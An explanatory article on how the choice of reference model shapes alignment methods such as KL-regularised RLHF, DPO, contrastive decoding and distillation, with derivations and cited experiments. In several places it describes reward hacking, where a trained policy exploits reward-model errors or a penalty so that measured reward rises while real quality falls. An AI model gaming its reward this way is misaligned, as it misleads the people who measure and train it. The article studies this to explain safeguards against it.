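# The Choice of Reference Model in Alignment Methods

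## What is a reference model, and which methods use one?

A reference model is a language model that another model is compared against. Many methods for training, steering and inspecting language models use a difference between two models, such as how much more probable a response has become since an earlier version, or which weights changed during training. The reference model, written π_ref, is usually frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the other model changes.

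*Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes the reference as "a saved set of parameters" whose outputs restrain the optimisation. The term is most common in RLHF, but models that serve a similar purpose have other names elsewhere, such as the "amateur" in contrastive decoding or the "pre-trained weights" in weight arithmetic. In all these cases, changing the reference changes the result, even if the model under study stays the same.

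### How a language model scores a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The model can also score text that already exists: run the finished response through it, read off the probability of each token that actually came next, and multiply. Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to represent, so practitioners add logarithms instead, as Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs*:

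log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, y_t its t-th token and y_<t the tokens before that one.

Suppose one model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the response is their product, 0.09, and its log-probability is −2.41 (with natural logarithms). A second model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, for a log-probability of −3.10. The difference of 0.69 is the log-ratio of the first model to the second. Since e^0.69 is about 2, the first model is twice as likely to produce this response.

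A log-probability is hard to interpret alone because it falls with every added token. A value of −300 could come from a clumsy paragraph or a perfectly good essay. Subtracting the reference's log-probability removes much of this effect, since length and rare names lower both models' values. But if the resulting log-ratio is large, we can't tell from it alone whether the first model gives the response an unusually high probability or the reference gives it an unusually low one.

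### The stages of training

Each stage of training produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, which can later serve as a reference. Pretraining, the first stage, trains a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and may continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then produces the SFT model by training the base model on prompts paired with example responses. It uses the same loss as pretraining, computed only on the response tokens.

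Preference training comes next and uses judgements about which of several responses is better. The model being trained at this stage is called the policy, written π_θ. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran all three stages on OpenAI's GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with example responses, had people rank model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

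The rankings in the middle of this process train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding an output layer that produces a single score. Its training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

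P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

When two responses have equal scores, a labeller has a 50% chance of preferring each one, and a response that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward model trained this way has no natural zero, and anyone who needs one has to define it separately.

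A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, including those that score highly only because of these errors. The measured reward then keeps rising while the quality that people wanted stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why RLHF normally adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that pure reward maximisation also favours a policy that puts all its probability on the single top-scoring text, or on a few tied ones. This would be a problem even with a flawless reward model, because people want a model that can produce more than the best text.

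### KL divergence

The penalty needs a measure of how far one model has moved from another. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities over samples from the first:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose that a question allows only two answers. The policy gives "yes" and "no" 50% each, and the reference gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%. Then

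KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The gap between the two directions widens quickly as the reference becomes less likely to give one of the answers. If its probability of "no" drops from 10% to 0.1%, the first figure rises to 2.76 and the second only to 0.69. As that probability approaches zero, the first grows without limit, while the second never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. RLHF normally uses the first direction, in which the samples come from the policy, so a policy incurs a large penalty if it often gives a response that the reference almost never gives.

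Training code can't compute this sum for real responses because there are too many possible texts, so it draws responses from the policy and averages their log-ratios. In the first version of the example, each "yes" contributes −0.59 and each "no" contributes +1.61, so the average over a small sample can be negative even though the true divergence is never negative. Lambert describes an alternative estimator that is less noisy and never falls below zero.

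### Five uses of a reference

| Method | Usual reference | What the method computes from it | What the reference stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised RLHF | The SFT model from which the policy starts | Log-ratio of policy to reference on the policy's own responses | A prior, or a safe policy |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | A frozen copy of the SFT model | Log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses | The source of the data |
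| Contrastive decoding | A smaller or otherwise weaker model | Next-token log-probabilities, for subtraction from a stronger model's | A catalogue of faults |
| Reward normalisation | The SFT model, sampled several times per prompt | A baseline reward for each prompt | A zero point for scores |
| Weight, output or activation comparison | The checkpoint from before the training in question | The difference in weights, responses or internal activity | The state before training |

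Any of the assumptions in the last column can fail. A reference may accurately record the model's state before training and still be a poor guide to safe behaviour.

In KL-regularised RLHF the policy receives the reward model's score minus a charge for its log-ratio. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this form in 2020 to train models that summarise Reddit posts:

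R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, which is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The second purpose concerns the reward model more than the reference model. Here, the reference model helps keep the policy to outputs for which the reward model's scores deserve some trust.

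Korbak and colleagues interpret the same penalty in Bayesian terms. The reference is a prior, a distribution held before seeing the evidence, and the reward is the evidence that updates it. The best possible policy then has an exact formula, which the next section covers. Developers may also hope that the reference is a safe policy, so that staying near it keeps behaviour acceptable. This is a stronger requirement, because a safe policy has to behave well already, while a prior is useful as long as it gives good responses some reasonable probability.

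DPO trains on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss compares the relative probability of the two responses under the policy with their relative probability under the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assumed that the SFT model had generated the responses in the pairs, so they used it as the reference. When the original SFT model was unavailable, they trained a substitute on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the true source of the data. Because the pairs and the reference stay fixed, the reference's log-probabilities need to be computed only once. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that computing them in advance halves peak memory use.

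Contrastive decoding involves no training, and it uses the reference as a model to move away from rather than stay close to. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) paired a large model, the expert, with a small one from the same family, the amateur. They chose tokens by subtracting the amateur's log-probability from the expert's, considering only tokens that the expert found plausible. Small models repeat themselves and lose coherence more often than large ones, so the subtraction should lower the scores of tokens that lead to these failures. In one example, the expert gave considerable probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which had already appeared in the text, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The subtraction favoured "1961". Because the method relies on the amateur's mistakes, using a better model as the amateur could well make the results worse.

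Preference data don't define a zero point for reward, so reward normalisation sets one. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) needed a threshold for when a response is good enough in order to train for helpfulness. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from the SFT model, scored them, and used as the baseline an estimate of the reward that 85% of such responses fall below. Easy and hard prompts therefore get different baselines, depending on what the SFT model can already do.

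Methods that compare weights use an earlier version of the model as the reference. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of the same model after fine-tuning and called the result a task vector. The subtraction is meant to leave only what fine-tuning added. Model diffing has a similar aim but compares two models' outputs or internal activations, sometimes with a crosscoder, a tool that learns a shared set of concepts for both models.

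### Reference models and reference answers

Papers also use "reference" for a text, such as a reference answer, which is a fixed response used to score others. Wang and colleagues used both a model and fixed text as references. They took their baseline for helpfulness from samples of the SFT model and their baseline for harmlessness from variations on "I can't answer that", since a plain refusal is harmless enough. Stiennon and colleagues also used a text reference when they shifted their reward model so that the dataset's human-written summaries, which they call reference summaries, scored zero on average. Their KL penalty used the supervised model, so replacing that model would have changed the penalty but not the zero point.

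A reference model can assign a probability to any response, and its training history affects all of those probabilities, so the developers' choice of checkpoint matters. A reference answer, which provides a score or a standard for human judges to compare against, stays the same whichever checkpoint they pick.

### One checkpoint in several roles

The SFT model appears in three rows of the table, and in practice it has other uses too. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised models to write the first summaries for people to compare, to initialise both the policy and the reward model, and as baselines in the evaluation. They also measured the KL penalty from the model that initialised the policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference as usually the checkpoint right after SFT. The reference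 needs no training of its own, and engineers often store it at reduced numerical precision to save memory.

When one checkpoint fills all these roles, the assumptions in the table are easy to confuse because the checkpoint satisfies several of them at once. If a developer instead downloads preference pairs generated by another model, the local SFT model is still the starting point for preference training but is no longer the source of the data.

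Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, criticize research for concentrating on how to hold a policy near its reference while mostly taking the reference itself as given. They describe a second common choice of reference besides the SFT model, a small distilled model trained to imitate a larger one. Such models take little compute to run and are easy to obtain, and the developer often wants a compact model in the end. These reasons don't bear on whether the model is a good prior or a safe policy.

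Some developers have recently stopped using a reference model in reinforcement learning. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the 2026 training recipe for GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. These systems act through tools over many steps, and the more pressing problem in training them is a mismatch between the policy being updated and the slightly different version that generated the training samples. That version is also a point of comparison, but it is updated along with the policy, whereas the usual RLHF reference stays fixed at the starting model.

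## What does KL-regularised training assume about its reference?

KL-regularised training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is the average reward of the policy's responses minus β times its divergence from the reference. This problem has an exact solution, which shows how much of the result comes from the reward and how much from the reference.

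### The optimal policy

The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit into a single average:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) − β log π(y | x)]

Taking β outside and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) gives

J(π) = β E_{y∼π}[log(π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) − log π(y | x)]

The product inside the first logarithm would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. Call its actual sum Z(x) and divide by it:

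π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting this back, the objective becomes

J(π) = β [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)]

Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. The last line implies that maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same task as moving the policy towards a fixed target distribution, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out. The reference and the reward together define that target.

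Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, but it cancels when we compare two responses:

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = [π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x)] · exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β)

Suppose that β is 0.1 and response A's reward is 0.5 higher than response B's. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of A against B by e^5, about 148. If those odds were 1 to 10, they become almost 15 to 1, and A gets about 94% of the two responses' combined probability. If they were 1 to 10,000, A gets only about 1.5%. The reward and β are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the reference.

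A smaller β would make A more likely than B. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two responses become equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the log of how many times more likely the lower-reward response is under the reference. A therefore overtakes B once β falls below about 0.22 in the first case, but only below about 0.054 in the second. They tested the rule in a simulation with two good responses, the higher-reward one being less likely under the reference. The rule predicted that the policy would switch to favouring that response at a β of about 0.13, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

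If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the optimal policy keeps the reference's odds between them at any positive β. Such ties are common in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference's distribution with the wrong answers removed. In theory, then, even a tiny penalty keeps the reference's odds among correct answers, whereas with no penalty all policies that always answer correctly score equally, whether they give one solution or a thousand.

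The same value of β can also have very different effects with different references. Dymetman calculates the β at which the optimal policy answers correctly 90% of the time. It is about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference is already right 90% of the time, β has to be infinite. Swapping the reference while holding β fixed therefore changes both where the policy starts and how far it should move.

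### Changing the reference changes the reward

Suppose that a developer replaces π_ref with another model, π′. The penalised reward for a response is now r − β log(π/π′). Adding and subtracting β log π_ref gives

r − β log(π/π′) = [r + β log(π′/π_ref)] − β log(π/π_ref)

The right-hand side is the penalised reward under the old reference, with an extra term in the reward. If both references give every response some probability, the two set-ups give every policy the same objective value and therefore have the same optimum. Replacing the reference is thus equivalent to keeping the old one and raising the reward for responses that the new reference makes more likely, while lowering it for those it makes less likely.

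These bonuses can be larger than the reward differences that the labelled data was meant to measure. In the example above, switching from the reference with odds of 1 to 10,000 to the one with odds of 1 to 10 multiplies the odds of A against B by 1,000. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.69, in A's favour, which is more than the reward gap of 0.5.

A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative KL divergence into the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its responses are, and the average log-probability of those responses under the reference. KL-regularised training therefore rewards a policy for three quantities: the original reward, β log π_ref, and β times the policy's entropy. The β log π_ref term favours fluent, conventional responses regardless of how the reward model scores them.

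GX-Chen and colleagues used the identity in the other direction, to cancel the reference's influence among good responses. Their method, MARA, picks one good response as an anchor. Every other response above a quality threshold gets the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio between the anchor's probability and its own under the reference. At the optimum, all the good responses are then equally likely. They tested MARA on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with a task in which "1" and "2" were both correct and earned the same reward. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often.

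The gains were less clear on open-ended chat prompts. Scores from a second reward model, not used in training, rose from about 1.3 with two standard methods to 1.45 with MARA, with standard errors of about 0.1. One of the three diversity measures did not improve. Still, the two-number task shows that correcting the reward alone can undo a bias that came from the reference.

### The reference as a prior

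Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence (the prior) by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The optimal policy has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues treat π_ref(y | x) as the prior and exp(r(x, y)/β) as the probability of the evidence. For example, suppose β is 1 and the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r(x, y)) is that probability, and the optimal policy is the reference's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

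At β = 0.1 the exponent is ten times as large, as if ten independent checks had given the same result. With the small values of β that developers commonly use, the reward therefore counts as very strong evidence.

This interpretation explains why the penalty helps to preserve fluency and variety. A text that was improbable under the reference stays improbable unless its reward is high, and a common text stays common unless its reward is low. The interpretation also connects training with filtering, because a developer who samples from the reference and discards unacceptable texts is drawing from the same kind of updated distribution without changing any weights. Finally, it distinguishes defining the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) later treated RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution.

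Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete. It doesn't explain why Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence during training, and it helps little in choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't establish that any particular checkpoint is a good prior. An SFT model's probabilities depend on a text's length and wording as well as its quality, and the formula carries all of this over.

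A prior should give good responses reasonable probability, its odds between equally good responses should be worth keeping, and it shouldn't be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows the danger of overconfidence outside language modelling. In one experiment, the reference policy's average behaviour stayed the same, at 60% of the best possible performance, while its variance shrank. As the variance approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and learning became unstable or failed. The next section discusses how a narrow language model, used as the reference, affects good responses it almost never produces.

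### Two other interpretations

Developers also use the reference to mark where the reward model is accurate. For this purpose, the right reference is the model that generated the responses people judged, even if a better model is available. If several models generated them, a mixture of those models would be more suitable than the policy's starting checkpoint.

The KL penalty is a crude way to keep the policy within the range of responses where the reward model is reliable. Within that range, there is no reason to favour responses that are more probable under the reference model, but the term β log π_ref does so everywhere. A threshold on π_ref would fit this purpose better.

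Some older evidence also weighs against relying on such a penalty. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) penalised an agent for leaving the distribution on which its reward function had been trained. It tested four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10, and none helped. The agent learned to exploit the penalty too, and performance got worse. However, the paper estimated the divergence with a separate trained network, which gave the agent a second set of errors to exploit. RLHF doesn't have that weakness, because a language model's log-probabilities are exact.

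The third, more modest interpretation is that the penalty keeps training stable by preventing large, sudden changes. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on training image generators, gives this reason and adds that the penalty preserves what the model learned in pretraining. If stability were the only purpose, any model close to the current policy could serve as the reference, and a recent copy of the policy would probably be best. This is one argument for reference resets, which a later section covers.

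But limiting the size of each step can't fully explain the role of a fixed reference. A step limit changes the path of training but not the optimum, whereas a fixed reference changes the optimum because β log π_ref remains in the objective even after the policy converges.

Experiments that weaken the penalty don't settle which interpretation is right. According to the review in *SAGE* (2026), policies trained with a weaker penalty or none often solve more problems when given many attempts, but training also often becomes unstable, with reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt. We would expect reward hacking if the reference had been keeping the policy where the reward model works, and instability if it had been limiting the size of each step.

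The disagreement matters most when the candidate models have different histories. Suppose a developer has a broad base model, a narrower SFT model from which the policy will start, and a reward model trained on responses from somebody else's chatbot. The Bayesian view may favour the base model, while a developer worried about the reward model's accuracy would choose the chatbot, and one worried about stability would choose the SFT model. Whatever the reason for choosing a particular reference, the optimiser receives the same term, β log π_ref, and the policy learns from the whole term, including parts unrelated to that reason.

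### Preference collapse

Even with a perfect reward model, the reference affects which views the policy expresses. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider questions on which people legitimately differ. They argue that if 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a well-aligned model should choose A over B 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a correct reward contains exactly this information, since the reward for A minus the reward for B is the log of 70/30.

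The optimal policy reproduces the 70% only if β is 1 and the reference gives A and B equal probability. If β is still 1 but the reference makes B nine times as likely as A, the odds for A are 7/3 × 1/9, or about 0.26, and the policy chooses A only 21% of the time. It then usually chooses the response that the minority prefers, even though the labelling and the reward contain no mistakes. If the reference gives A almost no probability, the policy does too, an extreme case that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

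An earlier explanation, from *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), instead attributes the disappearance of minority views to the reward model, which averages over groups of people who want different things. A better reward model could fix that problem, but not a bias that comes from the reference.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see whether such lopsided references occur in practice. The reference's relative probability for one response over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. This is good evidence that references give very uneven odds to individual texts, but weaker evidence that they do the same for opinions. A model can express one opinion in thousands of wordings, so it can strongly favour one text over another and still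 be able to produce the opinions in both.

To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which matches people's preferences exactly and doesn't depend on the reference. In practice, the text became incoherent. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B trained this way, compared with about 7 under the standard method. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the reward model had never learned to score them low enough.

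Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference back in a smaller role. In the revised version, responses with high enough probability under the reference get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the usual KL penalty. This is close to the threshold suggested above, with the reference marking where to trust the reward. The mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

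These results were measured against the reward model, so they don't show that the policy matched people's preferences any better. The entropy of Llama's responses also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to protect variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the threshold concentrates the policy on responses above it. They also concede that using the reference to decide what counts as natural text is somewhat arbitrary.

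*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also blames the KL penalty but emphasises its coefficient β more. Common values of β range from 0.01 to 0.1, which raise people's preferences to the 100th and 10th power respectively. With a neutral reference and β = 0.1, a split of 80% to 20% becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. The majority gains here because the penalty is weak, unlike in the previous example, where a strong penalty benefited the reference's favourite.

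One proposal is to give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, τ for the entropy and β for the reference's log-probability. With two possible answers, the optimal probability of each is proportional to π_ref^(β/τ) · p^(1/τ), where p is the share of people who prefer that answer. Setting τ to 1 stops training from exaggerating majorities, and a small β then weakens the reference's influence without removing it. At τ = 1 and β = 0.1, reference odds of 1 to 10,000 count as only about 1 to 2.5.

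In tests on Mistral-7B, this gave more varied responses with less loss of quality than the usual method of raising the sampling temperature. But the best settings lay between standard training and full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues' explanation is that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the training data, and much of this disagreement was probably noise. This also counts against Xiao and colleagues' ideal, because siding with the majority corrects an error if people disagree because some of them misread the question.

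*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence, since minimising the average over the policy's own samples tends to concentrate a model on one peak of its target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when a model is too inflexible to copy the target. A flexible model would reproduce every peak, so if variety disappears, the target probably lacked it.

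Dymetman's work suggests that we can't assume the policy is flexible enough to represent the target distribution. In a toy problem with nine correct sequences, the policy conditioned only on the previous token, so it couldn't match the target exactly. At β = 0.1 it put 97% of its probability on one sequence, although the same kind of policy could have come much closer to the target.

Reward maximisation itself may also cause collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only resists this push. In a simplified mathematical model with no KL term, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) finds that the kind of correct answer that starts out most likely eventually takes all the probability, even though every correct answer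 earns the same reward. This could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs lost one of two equally rewarded answers when the optimum should have kept the reference's odds. It also means that a policy trained without a reference still inherits its starting checkpoint's biases, and may exaggerate them.

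## What happens to good behaviour that the reference rarely produces?

Under the optimal-policy formula, even a very good response starts with a low probability if the reference almost never gives it. Coverage measures the size of this problem. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) defines a model's coverage as the average number of responses one must generate to get an optimal one. That number is 100 if the model gives an optimal response 1% of the time, and a million if it gives one only once in a million tries. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed, and that a model's pretraining loss can be a poor predictor of its performance after post-training.

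### Two traps

Cha and Cho object to distilling a model and then aligning it with the distilled model as both the starting point and the reference. Their earlier paper, *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, found that a student that learns from a more selective teacher produces better text on average but covers less of the original distribution. They expect this loss of coverage to cause two problems during alignment.

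Cha and Cho describe two problems with distilling a model before aligning it. The first is the sampling trap: if distillation has removed a good response, reinforcement learning may never reward it, because it can only reward responses that the policy produces. The second is the learning trap: even if the policy does produce the response, the KL penalty for making it common grows without limit as the reference's probability of producing it approaches zero. Cha and Cho therefore recommend aligning the larger model first and distilling it afterwards.

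The penalty is infinite only when the reference gives a response zero probability. Suppose the reference gives a good response one time in a million, and the reward for that response is 1 higher than for any other. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the good response by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, and the response has a probability of about 2%. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the probability is over 99%.

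The penalty is zero at first because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. A rare response therefore earns its full reward the first time it appears, and the penalty grows only as the response becomes more common. At β = 0.1, the penalty cancels the reward advantage once the response's probability reaches about 2%. At β = 0.05, the penalty never exceeds 0.69, even if the policy gives the response every time.

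Cha and Cho describe a similar trap in DPO, where the gradient vanishes if the reference strongly favours the rejected response. But their calculation assumes that the policy already assigns the two responses equal probability, by which point training has greatly raised the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one.

Lowering β does not solve the problem that the policy rarely samples the good response. If that response has a probability of one in a million, it takes about a million draws on average to produce it once, and there is still a 90% chance that it hasn't appeared after 100,000 draws.

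### Aligning before or after distillation

Cha and Cho first tested their argument on points in a plane instead of text. The true distribution was an equal mixture of eight round clusters, or modes, and they chose one as the target. They fitted a six-mode model to samples from this distribution, then distilled that model into students with three or four modes. One pipeline aligned the student directly, with the student as the reference. The other aligned the six-mode model and then distilled it to the same final size.

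In the illustrated example, distillation barely changed sample quality, but the average log-probability the model gave to true data fell from −2.01 to −2.96. The six-mode model produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-mode student.

They ran each setting with 20 random seeds and three algorithms: PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method in RLHF; GRPO, a simpler method that compares each reward with the average of its batch; and DPO. Aligning first gave higher reward and put more samples near the target in almost every setting. Its results were also more consistent across seeds, except when DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs, where the two pipelines varied about equally. Training the distilled student for longer didn't close the gap.

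The learning trap can explain only part of this failure. The modes seem to be 1.5 units apart. If so, the density of a mode next to the target is about e^22.5 times lower at the target's centre than at its own. The highest reward was 10, which can offset a factor of e^10 at β = 1 and e^20 at β = 0.5. The penalty is therefore enough to keep the optimal policy away from the target at β = 1, but the two nearly balance at 0.5, and the reward easily outweighs the penalty at much smaller values. Yet the distilled students often did badly at 0.5 and below too, so the cause there must lie elsewhere, perhaps in what they sampled or in how few modes they had. The reward also rose smoothly towards the target, so even samples that missed it gave information about which direction was better, unlike scores from a checker that only marks answers right or wrong.

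The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Cha and Cho treated the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the true distribution and trained a 360-million-parameter model on 10 million texts sampled from it. They distilled the 360M model into a 135-million-parameter student, sampling at a temperature of 0.95, which slightly favours more probable outputs. They then separately aligned the 360M model and the student with PPO and DPO, using β = 0.7 and three seeds. Finally, they distilled the aligned 360M model to 135M so that both pipelines ended at the same size.

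With PPO, aligning before distilling produced a final model with higher reward, a closer match to the target and better coverage of the original distribution. The aligned 360M model had already beaten the aligned student on reward and closeness to the target before it was distilled, so distillation can't account for the whole advantage. With DPO, aligning first also gave higher reward and a closer match to the target, but slightly lower coverage.

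However, this experiment didn't test whether a model can recover rare behaviour. Cha and Cho built the reward from another 135M model, which they distilled from the 360M model at a temperature of 0.8. Distilling at a low temperature concentrates on the teacher's most probable outputs, so the reward favoured text that the 360M model already tended to write. Every text also began from the prompt "The". The abstract of their ICML 2026 paper refers to capabilities that distillation removed, whereas the earlier version mentioned rare but desirable behaviours.

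### Coverage, model size or starting point?

In both experiments, the two pipelines aligned models that differed in size (six modes against three or four, or 360M parameters against 135M), starting checkpoint and reference. The results support aligning before distilling in these settings, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the reference. A cleaner test would start the same policy from the same checkpoint and change only the reference model in the KL penalty.

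*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) changed coverage while holding model size fixed. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the correct derivation for one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, before applying reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model reached about 85% on that problem, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. Model size can't explain the difference, but the result covers only one problem, and the fine-tuning gave the model its solution.

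Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In these puzzles, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes stops working for good, so the player should switch to another tool after a few failures. The researchers controlled how likely the model was to try switching by changing how often the training games showed a timely switch. They then used GRPO, which here drew a group of attempts at each problem and compared each attempt with the group's average. A group can reinforce switching only if at least one attempt switches and wins.

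The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn. Runs had a 10% chance of learning with about 10 expected groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. The total number of attempts was a poor guide because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 learned with groups of 256.

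The default runs had no KL penalty and no reference model, so the sampling trap doesn't depend on either. Model size, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference to the number of successful groups needed. A penalty of β = 1 towards the base model raised that number by only about half. This increase is surprisingly small, because with a reward of at most 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 can multiply the odds of an action by at most e, about 2.7. The result is therefore better evidence about how quickly learning starts than about how far it could eventually go under the penalty. For a rare response, the starting checkpoint's probabilities may matter more at first than the reference's, even though the two are the same model in ordinary RLHF.

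### How much coverage do offline and online methods need?

Offline methods such as standard DPO learn from a fixed set of preference pairs, while online methods generate new responses during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) proved that the two approaches need different kinds of coverage, assuming that the reference generated the pairs.

DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the reference must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C for some constant C. In one counterexample, there are three responses, and the reference produces only the first two. Suppose it gives each of those 50% and they are equally good, so the optimal policy is the same as the reference. Another policy gives them 45% each and the third response 10%. The DPO loss compares only the first two responses, and their ratio hasn't changed, so both policies have the same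 loss. This would be true even if the third response had 98%. Yet the second policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite, because it sometimes gives a response that the reference never gives.

Online RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's scores stay within a limit R′, the trained policy's divergence from the reference can't exceed 2R′/β, and the reference needs to cover only policies within that distance. This requirement is weaker, but it may still be demanding in practice. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound on divergence is 20, which allows policies that give some responses vastly more probability than the reference does.

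Neither result guarantees that training will find good behaviour missing from the reference. Song and colleagues compare the trained policy with the optimal policy under the KL penalty. The optimal policy would never give the third response in their example, even if that response were the best. The theorem protects against drifting to uncovered responses, most of which are probably bad.

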